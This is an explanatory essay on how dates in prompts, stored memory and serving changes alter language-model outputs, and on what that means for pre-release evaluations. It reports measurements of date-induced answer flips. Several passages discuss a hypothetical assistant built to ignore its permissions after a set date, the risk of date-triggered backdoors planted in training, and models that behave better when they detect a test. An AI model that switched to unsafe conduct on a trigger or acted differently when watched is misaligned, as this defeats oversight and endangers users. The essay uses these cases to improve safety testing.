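# Evaluating AI systems whose behaviour depends on the date or on time since deployment

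## How a language model learns the date

A pre-deployment evaluation is a set of tests that a developer, or an outside group with early access, runs on an AI system before its release. Some tests count how many exam questions the system answers correctly. Others check whether it refuses dangerous requests, or whether it stays within its permissions when it works on a computer without supervision. Developers, customers and regulators then treat the results as evidence of how the system will behave in use. The tests take days or weeks, but people can use the system for years, so relying on the results assumes that it will answer a request months later much as it did during the test. Judging that assumption requires knowing how the passage of time could affect the system.

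Most of these systems rely on a large language model, a program that takes text as input and produces more text. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The basic operation of every such model is to continue a sequence of tokens, according to *Chat templates* by Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts many of the openly published models. The continuation depends on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. After training, the weights stay the same until somebody replaces them.

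### Fixed weights contain no clock

Take a model with weights *w*, running on machinery in some state *c*: the processors, the numerical precision, the rule for picking the next token, any filters before or after the model. For an input *x*, the whole arrangement gives each possible output *y* a probability

P(*y* | *x*, *w*, *c*).

The time of day and the year do not appear in this expression, so time can change the output only by changing the input, the weights, or the hardware and software that run the model.

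Most services draw each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same question can get two different answers within a minute. This variation is not evidence that the model's behaviour depends on time, because the probabilities have not changed. To remove the randomness, researchers use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, or fix the random seed.

Researchers can test the claim directly once they remove chance. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) describe standard language models as deterministic functions, provided that the entire configuration stays identical. Their repeated runs gave identical outputs whenever they held the date in the prompt constant. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) reran 786 stored prompts on one model under a fixed date, and all 786 responses matched the originals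 byte for byte. Both teams controlled the hardware for these runs. Someone who rents a model over the internet usually cannot keep *c* constant and may not learn that it has changed.

### Snapshots and the training cutoff

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model's weights, usually named by its release date. For example, claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 is a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 29 September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company never updates the weights behind an existing model ID; a new version gets a new ID. Newer Claude IDs also refer to snapshots, although they contain no date. The shorter alias claude-sonnet-4-5 points to the most recent dated snapshot of that version, so a program that uses the alias could reach different weights in different months even if its code doesn't change.

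The promise covers only the model. Anthropic warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change while the snapshot stays fixed, and that these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. In the notation above, a snapshot name fixes *w* but not all of *c*.

The training cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. The edge is blurred. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's *Choosing a model* gives two dates: the training data runs through July 2025, but the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable only through January 2025. Nor does a cutoff identify a model. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 all have a cutoff of January 2026 in Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*

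Every real deployment takes place after the cutoff, because a developer can train only on text that already exists and then has to finish the training, test the model and release it. Llama 3.2, a family of models from Meta, has a stated cutoff of December 2023, and Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) gives the release date as 25 September 2024, almost nine months later. The gap keeps growing for as long as the model is in use, so a copy that answers a question in July 2026 does so about two and a half years after its data ended.

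A model's training data contains many dates, so its weights hold rough information about the period in which the data ends. Researchers have separately studied which year models treat as the current one on that basis. Because a model is released after its training data ends, any more exact information about the present has to come from outside the weights.

### Seven routes

| Route | What it changes | Does it carry the calendar date? | Does it carry time since deployment? |
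|---|---|---|---|
| Date in the system prompt | Input | Yes | Only by subtraction from a known release date |
| Clock or search tool | Input | Yes, when the model uses the tool | Only by subtraction |
| Timestamps in files and emails | Input | As an earliest possible date | Sometimes, as in a log of the system's own work |
| News from after the training cutoff | Input | Roughly, as an earliest possible date | No |
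| Stored memory | Input | If the entries have dates | Yes |
| Updated weights | Weights | Indirectly, through newer training data | Yes, where training continues during use |
| Changes in the hosting service | Machinery | No | Only loosely: they fall when the provider makes them |

The system prompt is text that comes before the user's message. A developer may write it, or software may insert it automatically. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues explain that providers commonly put the current date there so that the model can answer questions that depend on it.

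A model with access to tools can look up the date. OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models to use a Python interpreter and a web browser, according to its guide to their prompt format. One line of Python returns the date on the host machine. The model has to make the call, though, so the date may appear in one run of a test and not the next. Web search can also change the model's input in tests that have nothing to do with the date, because the same query returns different pages in different months.

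A model can use files, emails and news to infer the earliest possible current date. If an email is dated 3 March 2026, the present is no earlier than that day but could be much later. An undated mention of an election's winner works the same way if the election came after the model's training cutoff. A test that reuses one fixed mailbox therefore always has the same apparent date, while real users' mailboxes keep receiving newer emails.

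Stored memory is the most obvious sign of how long a system has been deployed. Some products save notes from earlier sessions and include them in later inputs. The store is empty on the first day and grows with use, regardless of the date. An agent that runs for weeks on one task accumulates a transcript that has much the same effect. Weight updates can also accumulate over a deployment, while changes in the hosting service follow the provider's engineering schedule or, in some cases, the load at a given hour.

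### The same question on two days

The route through the system prompt is the easiest to follow from start to finish, because every step is public in Llama 3.2. Like most chat models, Llama 3.2 comes with a chat template, which is code that arranges messages into the single string of text that the model processes. The template is stored in a file alongside the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens.

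Suppose someone sends a question from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models, to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has about three billion weights. The task is to find all zeros of x² + 1 in Z₂, the number system that contains only 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0. The sender writes no system prompt and mentions no date.

The template assembles the input before the model runs. It first checks whether the sender's program has supplied a date through the variable date_string. If not, it calls the function strftime_now, which returns the host computer's current date and time; Hugging Face's *Writing a chat template* notes that system messages often require this. The template then prints the fixed line "Cutting Knowledge Date: December 2023", followed on the next line by "Today Date:" with the day, month and year. Any system prompt from the developer comes next, and then the question.

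On 10 February 2025 the second line ends in "10 Feb 2025", and two days later in "12 Feb 2025". Llama's tokenizer treats the day as one token, so the two inputs differ in exactly one token. The model computes each part of its answer from everything before it, so this difference feeds into every later step. Zahran and colleagues ran this item under both dates with greedy decoding and everything else fixed. Under 10 February the model calculated 1² + 1 = 2 and chose the wrong answer, "no zeros". Under 12 February it calculated 1² + 1 = 0 and chose the correct answer, x = 1. The date has no bearing on the algebra, but the team found switches of this kind in every model they tested.

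The two printed lines also give a rough estimate of the model's age. On 12 February 2025, the date in the prompt was more than thirteen months after the model's cutoff, but Meta had released the model only 140 days earlier. To estimate the time since release, one has to know or guess how long after the end of the data the developer released the model.

The printed date may not be today's. If the software that runs the template is too old to provide strftime_now, the Llama 3.2 template uses a fixed date, 26 July 2024. In the Hugging Face discussion *Apply chat template function strange behaviour*, rstaruch asked whether the two lines were intentional. A reply from Meta's Llama organisation confirmed that they were, and that the date follows the current date unless the user overrides it. Another participant objected that it was November and the prompt still showed 26 July. Zahran and colleagues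 found the same July date in the saved prompts of a Llama 3.2 run that the Open LLM Leaderboard had carried out on 27 September 2024. A fixed date makes a test easier to repeat, but the tested prompt then differs from the one that a customer with newer software will send.

Templates differ in how they supply the date. Of the six models that Zahran and colleagues examined, five have templates that take the date from the system clock, while Llama 3.1's template prints 26 July 2024 unless the caller supplies another date. The templates for IBM's Granite and for Mistral's model put the date in a default system prompt, which is lost when a developer writes their own. A tester who leaves the system prompt empty could therefore evaluate the model with a date, and a company that adds its own instructions could deploy it without one. Templates also change. In the Hugging Face discussion *new tokenizer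 contains the cutoff date and today date by default*, yuchenlin reported that an update to the template file had added lines for both dates to every prompt. Such an update changes the model's input even if the weights stay the same.

Anyone who runs an open model can see all this and control it by passing a date_string, overriding the system prompt or editing the template, but few people seem to do so. Zahran and colleagues read the code of eleven widely used evaluation programs and leaderboards, and found that none fixes the template's date by default. They also checked 16 conference papers whose experiments used a model with a date-inserting template. None of the papers states the date that appeared in its prompts, though 13 name the type of graphics processor.

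### When the provider adds the date

With a hosted model, the provider's server assembles the prompt out of the tester's sight, so part of the input is missing from the tester's record. OpenAI's guide, for example, says that people who use gpt-oss through an API (a connection by which one program sends requests to another) don't need to worry about the prompt format, because the provider handles it.

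Testers can detect an injected date only indirectly, through the model's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for the date with an empty system prompt, and it answered correctly. They then asked Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba whose default template contains no date, through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. With no tools or internet access, Qwen3 answered 10 July 2026, the actual date. Neither the weights nor the template could have supplied that date, so the provider must have added it. A tester who had read Qwen3's published template would have wrongly concluded that the prompt contained no date.

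Telling a model to assume a different date does not always work. In February 2026, a developer described a failed attempt in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*. The developer's test contained search results from a particular day and required the model to work out the best next date for an appointment, so the test needed a fixed current date. The developer told four models to treat 6 February as the current date. GPT-5.2 and two of Google's Gemini models did so, but GPT-5-mini answered 12 February, the date in a system message that the developer had not written. Its explanation was that the system message took precedence.

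This is a single informal trial, but the result fits the way OpenAI ranks instructions. The gpt-oss format splits what others call the system prompt into a system message, which holds the cutoff and the current date, and a developer message, which holds the customer's instructions. The system message takes priority when they conflict. If GPT-5-mini uses the same ranking, it will follow the provider's date over a developer's. The developer asked OpenAI for a way to turn off the injected date or, preferably, override it, so that test prompts would match real ones exactly. Without such a setting, any date a tester gave GPT-5-mini other than the date of the test contradicted the hidden one.

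## The assumption that behaviour stays the same over time

In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) use the term "time invariance" for the assumption that a model's average performance does not depend on when someone queries it. They find this assumption implicit in many studies that use or examine language models. They state it for fixed conditions, meaning the same model snapshot, prompt and hyperparameters (settings such as temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token). Their own measurements of OpenAI's GPT-4o conflicted with the assumption.

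### What has to stay constant

To state the assumption exactly, it helps to separate the part of the input that the sender chooses from the parts that change by themselves. Let *x* now stand for the request alone, including any instructions that the sender attaches. Let *d* be the date that reaches the model, *m* the stored memory, and *s* the serving conditions, which the earlier formula called *c*. For one snapshot, each output *y* is a random draw from

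P(*y* | *x*, *d*, *m*, *s*).

A system is time-invariant over a period if, for every request *x*, this distribution stays the same throughout the period, however *d*, *m* and *s* change.

The phrase "the same prompt" is ambiguous when a chat template or provider inserts the date. If that date counts as part of the prompt, requests on different days have different prompts, and a model whose answers depend on the date still counts as time-invariant. The definition above excludes that date from the request, because a customer may get the current date in the prompt without asking for it.

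Now let V(*d*, *m*, *s*) be the model's average score on a fixed set of questions with a fixed answer key. Write 0 for the day of release and 1 for some later day. The change in the score between the two days is the sum of three steps:

| Step | Change in score |
|---|---|
| New date | V(*d*₁, *m*₀, *s*₀) − V(*d*₀, *m*₀, *s*₀) |
| Fuller memory | V(*d*₁, *m*₁, *s*₀) − V(*d*₁, *m*₀, *s*₀) |
| New serving conditions | V(*d*₁, *m*₁, *s*₁) − V(*d*₁, *m*₁, *s*₀) |

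The score from release still holds on a later day if the effects of the new date, the stored notes and any updates to the service add up to zero. Each effect may be zero, or they may cancel out. If the new date lowers the score by four points and an update raises it by four, there is little reason to expect the same score a month later. Before release, a tester can measure the effect of the date by changing it in the prompt, and can estimate the effect of the notes by writing a plausible set of them. Nobody can measure the effect of an update that the provider has not yet written.

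Asking more questions does not correct for a change in the model's behaviour over time, as Tschisgale and Wulff explain. Suppose the model's true rate of correct answers is 80 percent in March and 70 percent in September. Ten thousand answers from March give the March rate to within about one percentage point, but that estimate is ten points too high for September. If the tester collects half of the answers in each month, the average is 75 percent, which was not the model's rate in either month and would change with a different split of the questions.

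### Three readings and four hard cases

People who say that a model "hasn't changed" could mean that its weights are the same, which is what Anthropic promises for a snapshot. They could also mean that the same request still gets the same distribution of answers, as in the definition above, or that the average score is the same. Tschisgale and Wulff use both of these last two meanings. They define time invariance as stable average quality, and later describe repeated queries as independent draws from one unchanging distribution.

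If the distribution of a system's answers stays the same, its average score will too, provided that the questions and the answer key don't change. But the average can stay the same while the distribution changes, because gains on some questions can offset losses on others. Fixed weights don't guarantee that either will stay the same, because *d*, *m* and *s* can still change.

Four imaginary systems show how much the choice of reading matters. The first is a model asked what day it is. The second is a tax assistant in a country where the tax-free allowance rises from 10,000 to 12,000 on 1 January. The third is a model that gets 80 out of 100 exam questions right on Monday. On Tuesday, with only the date changed, it gets ten of those 80 wrong and ten of the other 20 right. The fourth is a coding assistant that respects its permissions until 1 March 2027 and ignores them from then on.

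| System | Same weights? | Same distribution of answers? | Same average score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that gives the day | Yes | No | Yes, if the answer key follows the calendar |
| Tax assistant | Yes | No | Yes, if the answer key follows the law |
| Model whose answers flip | Yes | No | Yes |
| Assistant that turns unsafe | Yes | No | No, but only tests dated March 2027 or later reveal it |

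The dangerous assistant is as stable as the others if stability means unchanged weights. A measure based on the distribution of answers would rate the model that correctly says "Tuesday" as no more stable than the dangerous one. The average score is closest to what an evaluator wants, but it doesn't detect the answers that flip.

### Which changes an evaluator should look for

The way out is to let the standard depend on the date. For each request and date, let A(*x*, *d*) be the set of acceptable answers. The facts settle what belongs in the set for a question about the calendar, the law settles it for a tax question, and the developer's rules settle it for a request to delete somebody's files. The quantity that should stay constant is the probability of an acceptable answer,

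a(*x*, *d*) = P(*y* ∈ A(*x*, *d*) | *x*, *d*, *m*, *s*).

Date dependence is legitimate when a system's answers change because the acceptable answers have changed. It is unwanted when the acceptable answers stay the same but the system becomes less likely to give one, or when they change and the system's answers don't change to match.

By this standard, the model that names the day is behaving correctly. The tax assistant is too, if it gives the current allowance as 10,000 on 31 December and 12,000 the next morning. If asked for the allowance for the year ending 31 December, it should say 10,000 on both days. A tester should ask both questions, because an assistant that replaces the old figure everywhere at midnight would get only the first one right.

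The flipping model fails on individual questions even though its average score stays the same. This matters little to a company that compares two models by their average scores, but a student who needs the answer to one algebra problem will get a wrong answer if they ask on a day when the model fails that problem. The coding assistant becomes much less likely to behave acceptably on 1 March 2027, although the permissions are the same as on the day before.

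It also helps to ask what causes a change. *The Problem Of Grue Isn't* (2015) points out that autumn leaves change colour around a predictable date, which surprises nobody because we know the cause. Likewise, the evaluator can attribute the tax assistant's new answer to the new law. But knowing the cause is not enough to make a change legitimate. If somebody trained the coding assistant to switch in March 2027, we would know the cause of that change too. The cause also has to lie in the task, as it does when the law changes.

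Some cases are hard to classify even with the right definition. A model might add more warnings to its medical advice as the date moves further from its training cutoff. The extra warnings are reasonable for treatment guidelines, which doctors revise, but pointless for the number of bones in the hand. Someone therefore has to decide for each request what the date should change.

### From a passed test to good behaviour in use

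Concluding that a system will behave well in use because it passed an evaluation requires at least the following premises. Each faces an objection, and some replies are stronger than others.

1. *The test measured the behaviour correctly.* Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, object that a system may fail a test of some dangerous ability only because the testers did not bring the ability out. For misuse by people, testers can reply by taking more access than users will have, such as a version without safety training. For harm that a system causes on its own initiative, Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify the premise at present.

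2. *The test requests resemble the requests in use.* Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose tests include little snow and whose owner lives where it snows constantly. Dates are an extreme case of this mismatch: tests that all carry the date of release week contain no later dates, and all use after that week does. More tests of the same kind would not help, and Srivastava proves limits on what such testing can establish. But a tester knows in advance which dates are coming, and can include them.

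3. *The customer runs the system that the tester examined.* An alias, or a date line that only one of the two prompts contains, can make the systems differ. The tester can name the exact snapshot and publish the full prompt, except for any text that a hosted provider adds.

4. *The system does not behave better because it is in a test.* A model may recognise that somebody is testing it, an ability called evaluation awareness, and a date that looks wrong could be one of the clues. Testers can make their tests more realistic and compare the results with records of ordinary use. This reduces the worry without removing it, since a model could respond to some clue that the testers overlooked.

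5. *Acceptable answers stay as likely later as they were during the test.* The date, the memory and the service can all change after the test. But a change in the conditions need not change the behaviour. A model can read a new date and still refuse the same dangerous requests. The premise may well be true of a given system, but the original test supplies no evidence for it unless the tester varied those conditions.

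6. *The system can meet the standard that applies later.* A legislature may pass a tax law that did not exist when the tester wrote the answer key. A perfectly time-invariant assistant would then go on giving the old answer. The developer can supply the new law in the prompt or as a search result, or the assistant can warn that its information may be out of date. Testers can check before release whether it does either correctly, using an invented law.

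If one of these premises fails, the system may still behave well. The passed test just no longer gives a reason to expect it.

### Goodman's emeralds

A developer might defend time invariance by arguing that the model has behaved well every day so far, so it will probably behave well tomorrow. The philosopher Nelson Goodman identified a problem with this kind of reasoning. He invented the colour word "grue", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* defines using a future time *t*. An object is grue if somebody examines it before *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue.

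Every green emerald examined so far is therefore also grue. The observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first emerald examined after *t* would be green according to one statement and blue according to the other. Since anyone can choose a different *t*, there are endless rival predictions, and past observations give no way to choose between them.

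*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) applies the puzzle to AI by defining "saferous" as safe while some condition E holds and dangerous otherwise. If E held throughout training, the developer trained the system on saferous responses just as much as on safe ones. If E is "the date is before 1 March 2027", every safe answer in a test dated 2026 is also saferous. The coding assistant in the table would therefore have a flawless record through 28 February 2027.

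Goodman anticipated the objection that a word like "saferous" is contrived because its definition mentions a date. He defined a companion to "grue", "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before *t* and green otherwise. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before *t*, and bleen otherwise", so in that language "green" is the word whose definition mentions a time. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) recounts a similar reply to the suggestion that we prefer the simpler hypothesis, which is that what counts as simple depends on the language. Goodman's own solution was that "green" is better entrenched, because people have used it in far more past predictions.

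Entrenchment is a reasonable guide for emeralds, but it is less reliable for AI systems. A developer or an attacker can train a model on examples in which the right response depends on the date, and then the odd-looking hypothesis correctly describes the model. Newly released models also have a short history of use. For an ordinary model, "saferous" is still less likely than "safe". If the training data showed no link between dates and harmful conduct, that is a reason to doubt that the model learned one. But this reason depends on knowing how the developer trained the model. A long run of good answers under earlier dates would look the same under either hypothesis.

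### What changes when the tester can set the date

*Counterfactuals and Grue* describes a popular answer to Goodman's riddle that appeals to what would have happened in other circumstances. If nobody had observed a particular green emerald, it would still have been green, but it would not have been grue. Goodman's observer can believe this but cannot check it directly, because no one can examine an emerald after *t* until *t* has passed.

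Someone testing a language model is in a better position, because they can write the inputs from which the model learns the date. In November 2026, the tester can put 2 March 2027 in the prompt, send a request that the coding assistant should refuse, and read the answer. If the assistant's switch in behaviour depends on the date in the prompt, the tester will see it four months early.

A test with the date set to the last planned day of use will catch a model that turns unsafe on or before that day and stays unsafe, as long as the change shows up in its responses to the tester's requests. A model that misbehaves on only one day is much harder to catch, because a tester who tries one date per week leaves six days out of seven untested.

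Setting the date in a test rules out only one family of rival hypotheses, because the E in "saferous" can be any condition that held in every test. The model might ignore the printed date or detect that it is false. Its behaviour might also depend on a news event that hasn't happened yet, or on a memory larger than any the tester tried.

A model whose behaviour depends on the date can still be tested, because the date is an input, like the language of the question. A test in English is informative about how a model behaves in English, even if the model behaves differently in French. Similarly, results from prompts that all carry a November 2026 date are results for November 2026, and extending them to 2027 requires either tests under 2027 dates or a separate reason to think that the date makes no difference.

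### Writing the assumption down

A reader can judge the assumption that behaviour stays the same over time only if the developer states it. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify each assumption behind their evaluations, and that outside experts review the justifications. If a developer can't justify its assumptions, Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody should draw conclusions about the model's capabilities beyond the specific tests, and they suggest that regulation could halt development.

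For existing models, they list three assumptions: that the testers have considered every relevant way of causing harm, that the test tasks are good stand-ins for the dangerous ones, and that the testers have brought out the model's full abilities. The list, which they say is incomplete, should also include the assumption that behaviour stays the same over time. Under their own rule, a developer who has not justified that assumption has results only for the days on which the tests ran.

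Adding E raises two difficulties. First, any condition can serve as E, so a complete list would never end. A workable list would include only conditions that a known mechanism connects to the model's output, such as the date, the memory and the serving conditions. Second, no developer can show how a model will behave on software that does not exist yet, so a strict reading of the rule could block every release. The developer can instead make a narrower claim, for example that a named snapshot refused 99 percent of a published set of requests under prompt dates from January 2027 to December 2028, with up to six months of stored notes, on the service as it stood in November 2026. Outside experts could check each part of that claim, and customers could see from the last part that a change to the service calls for a new test.

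## How much the date in the prompt changes results

In 2026, two teams each gave language models the same questions under many dates, changing only the date line in the prompt. The questions covered subjects such as algebra, anatomy and programming, where the right answers don't depend on the date, so any effect of the date on the models' answers is unwanted.

### Answers flip while the average barely moves

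Zahran and colleagues tested six open models with between 3 and 24 billion weights: Meta's Llama 3.2 and Llama 3.1, Hugging Face's SmolLM3, IBM's Granite, Mistral Small, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. They tested each model on four subjects from MMLU and on three other benchmarks. GSM8K contains school-level mathematics word problems, IFEval contains instructions that a program can check (such as a ban on commas), and HumanEval requires models to write short Python functions, which are then run.

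Every model answered 96 questions per benchmark under each of nine dates: a baseline in June or July 2026 and eight random dates from 2024 to 2026. Nine dates make 36 pairs. All runs used greedy decoding, so only the date can explain a difference within a pair.

The team's main measure is churn, the share of test items that switch between correct and incorrect when one condition changes. Suppose a new date turns *L* right answers wrong and *G* wrong answers right in a test of *n* questions. Then

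churn = (*L* + *G*) / *n*, while the change in score = (*G* − *L*) / *n*.

Across the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, the median churn (the share of answers that flipped between two dates) was 6.6 percent, and the highest was 23.7 percent. The median change in score was smaller, at 2.3 percentage points. For SmolLM3 on HumanEval, a change of date flipped 20.5 percent of the answers, on average, but moved the score by 3.5 points.

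The small change in the score is about what chance would produce if each flipped answer were equally likely to be a gain or a loss. With 96 questions and 6.6 percent churn, roughly six answers flip, so gains and losses would differ by about two questions on average, or 2.1 points. An ordinary change of date therefore changes which questions these models get right, but doesn't seem to make them better or worse overall.

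The team also compared three pairs of consecutive days to find out what a rerun on the next day would change. The median churn was 4.3 percent. They then kept the date fixed and changed only the batch size, the number of requests that the hardware processes together, which affects how the arithmetic rounds. The churn was 4.2 percent.

| Model | Churn, two dates in 2024–2026 | Churn, consecutive days | Churn, new batch size | Answers whose text differs, two dates in 2024–2026 |
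|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 8.0% | 4.2% | 5.5% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 6.3% | 3.6% | 4.7% | 68% |
| SmolLM3 (3B) | 15.9% | 16.0% | 16.4% | 68% |
| Granite 3.3 (8B) | 5.9% | 6.1% | 4.9% | 69% |
| Mistral Small (24B) | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.9% | 38% |
| gpt-oss (20B) | 9.5% | 8.9% | 8.6% | 81% |

Only the two Llama models change more answers when the date moves by months or years than when it moves by one day. For the other four, either date change flips about the same share of answers as a new batch size does, which suggests that the meaning of the date has little effect. On some questions, two answers are probably almost tied for these models, so nearly any disturbance can change which one they give.

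The second team's data support this explanation. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B gave its chosen answer an average probability of 84 percent on the MMLU questions where its choice stayed the same across dates, and 42 percent on those where it changed. Low confidence is not a reliable sign in every model that an answer will change with the date, though. Google's Gemma 3 4B averaged 89 percent even on the questions where its answer changed.

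The text of the answers changes far more often than their correctness, as the last column of the table shows. Zahran and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.4, compare pairs of differing answers to the same IFEval instruction without knowing which date had produced each answer. For pairs of dates from 2024 to 2026, it consistently preferred one of the answers in 61 to 73 percent of comparisons. I would be cautious about treating that figure as a measure of change in quality, because a judge may well prefer one of any two differing answers, whatever made them differ, and the control used only identical answers.

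### The best and worst dates of a year

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested nine models, with 4 to 120 billion weights, on prompts dated from 1 January to 31 December 2024. They wrote the same date line into every prompt, whether or not the model's template has one. On multiple-choice exams, they took the most probable letter as the model's answer. For longer answers, they used each model's default temperature with a fixed random seed. They reported the gap between each model's results on its best and worst dates.

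| Benchmark | Average gap over nine models | Largest gap | Largest gap in questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.30 points | 3.51 points | 10 of 285, or 493 of 14,042 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 3.80 points | 6.06 points | 12 of 198 |
| HumanEval | 4.81 points | 7.32 points | 12 of 164 |
| GSM8K | 7.75 points | 14.42 points | 19 of 132, or 190 of 1,319 |

Two rows give two counts because the published gaps don't seem to match the published test sizes. The paper lists 1,319 questions for GSM8K and mentions no smaller sample. Yet eight of the nine GSM8K gaps match a whole number of questions out of 132 to two decimal places. For example, 3.03 points is 4 questions and 9.85 points is 13. The largest gap, 14.42, is the exception, since 19 questions would give 14.39. Seven of the nine MMLU gaps likewise fit a test of 285 questions, which would be five from each of MMLU's 57 subjects.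 If the study used samples of these sizes, its largest gap is 19 questions rather than 190.

The gap between the best and worst dates grows with the number of dates tested, which could explain why these gaps look much larger than the 2.3 points that separate two dates in the other study. If scores vary from date to date like independent draws from a bell curve, two random dates differ by 1.1 standard deviations on average, while the best and worst dates of a year differ by about 5.9. A typical difference of 2.3 points between two dates would then correspond to a gap of about 12 points between the best and worst dates of a year.

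The number of questions matters as much as the number of dates. Suppose churn between any two dates is 6.6 percent and each flip is equally likely to help or hurt. The expected gap between the best and worst dates in a year is then about 9 points for a test of 132 questions and about 3 points for a test of 1,319. The reported GSM8K average of 7.75 is close to 9, so random flips on a small test could explain it even if the date has no effect on accuracy.

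The random seed also makes results on the longer tasks harder to interpret. With a fixed seed, reruns under one date are identical, but once a new date changes one word of an answer, the later random draws apply to a different text. Changing the date then has much the same effect as changing the seed. The team's comparison of sources of variation doesn't include the seed, so their GSM8K and HumanEval gaps may partly be ordinary sampling noise.

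Longer answers give the date more chances to affect the result. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU varied more with the date when it was asked to reason step by step than when its answer letter was read off directly. Showing the models five solved examples first only reduced the average gap across the three multiple-choice exams from 2.52 to 2.27 points. In machine translation, the date changed scores by up to 2.84 points on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. Researchers in that field often report progress in fractions of a point.

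### Rankings, trends and a week of GPT-5.1

Small changes in score can reorder a leaderboard. With the date set to 26 June 2024, Qwen3-Next came first on MMLU and GPT-OSS 120B second. With the date set to 27 June, they swapped places, and Llama 3.1 70B rose from fifth to third. Without a date in the prompt, the top two models were already close, at 83.3 and 82.6 percent, and the next three scored between 78.1 and 79.8. Gemma 3 4B, at 54.4 percent, stayed far behind on every date. This is a good reason to distrust rankings based on differences of one or two points, though not those based on differences of twenty.

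Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found no date that suits every model. Across the 27 combinations of model and multiple-choice exam, the median correlation between accuracy and the date's position in the year was 0.02. When they compared two models on the same exam, a given date put both scores on the same side of their yearly averages 51 percent of the time, close to chance.

Individual models may still have a trend. The 27 correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.53, and a year of independent daily noise would almost never produce values that far from zero. Some models' scores must therefore rise or fall over longer stretches of the calendar, but in different directions, so the trends cancel in the median. Scores without a date fell within the range of the dated prompts' scores, so a date line does not in itself lower accuracy.

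The team also tested one hosted model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, where they could not set the date. They used a named snapshot with an empty system prompt and reasoning turned off, and ran the three multiple-choice exams on each day from 3 to 9 December 2025. Accuracy on GPQA varied by up to 4 points, or about eight questions. They ran every exam twice per day, and the two scores always matched.

The team concluded from the matching scores that the change of date caused the variation between days. That is plausible, but the matches only show that scores were stable within a day. OpenAI could have changed its hardware or software overnight, which would produce the same pattern. Running the test with several different dates in the prompt on the same day would separate the two explanations, but the testers could not control the date that the server inserted.

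### Does the date matter more than batch size?

The two studies seem to disagree about how much the date matters. Zahran and colleagues found that moving the date by one day flips about as many answers as changing the batch size. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues concluded that the date has a larger effect than batch size, numerical precision or the type of graphics processor.

The results differ partly because the two teams report different headline figures. One compares pairs of dates, while the other reports the gap between the best and worst dates of a year. Comparing that yearly gap with the effect of a single change in batch size would exaggerate the importance of the date, because a year has hundreds of dates and any of them could produce an extreme score.

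Sanz-Guerrero's team, though, based its direct comparison on the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean), which doesn't automatically grow with the number of dates. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the coefficient was 0.78 percent across dates and 0.61 percent across eight batch sizes. A standard deviation estimated from eight values is uncertain by about a quarter, so this difference is weak evidence that the date matters more than the batch size.

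The other team found similar results for the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. Switching between two random dates flipped 6.3 percent of its answers, changing the batch size flipped 4.7 percent, and moving the date by one day flipped 3.6 percent. Whether the date affects this model more than batch size does therefore depends on how far apart the compared dates are.

Changing other parts of a prompt can affect results about as much as changing the date. When Sanz-Guerrero's team tried six wordings of the system prompt, the coefficient of variation was again 0.78 percent, and changing the user's stated location had an effect of comparable size. Unlike the wording and the batch size, however, the date changes unless someone holds it constant.

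### Searching for the worst date

Eight random dates say little about the worst case. Zahran and colleagues therefore screened all 1,096 real dates from 2024 to 2026. For each date, they measured how far the model's output probabilities moved from those under the baseline date, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*y*) log [*P*(*y*) / *Q*(*y*)].

Here *P* gives the probabilities under the baseline date and *Q* those under the new one. The divergence is zero when the two are identical and grows as they differ more. For each combination of model and benchmark, the team ran the full test under the six dates with the largest divergence.

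None of the 144 comparisons with the baseline showed a statistically significant loss. The largest loss was 12.5 points, for gpt-oss on IFEval when the prompt gave the date as 2 February 2024. With that date, the model more often kept writing without reaching a final answer. gpt-oss scored 49.0 percent on IFEval with one date in the three-year window and 72.9 percent with another, so two ordinary dates can happen to give very different scores.

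The screen could have missed an ordinary date that lowers accuracy. With 144 comparisons, the team divided the usual 5 percent significance threshold by 144 to limit false alarms. To pass that threshold, a date would have had to turn at least 13 of the 96 answers from right to wrong without correcting any. The screen also shortlisted dates by how much they changed the output, and a large change in the output need not lower accuracy. In 21 of the 24 combinations, the shortlisted dates did no more harm than random ones.

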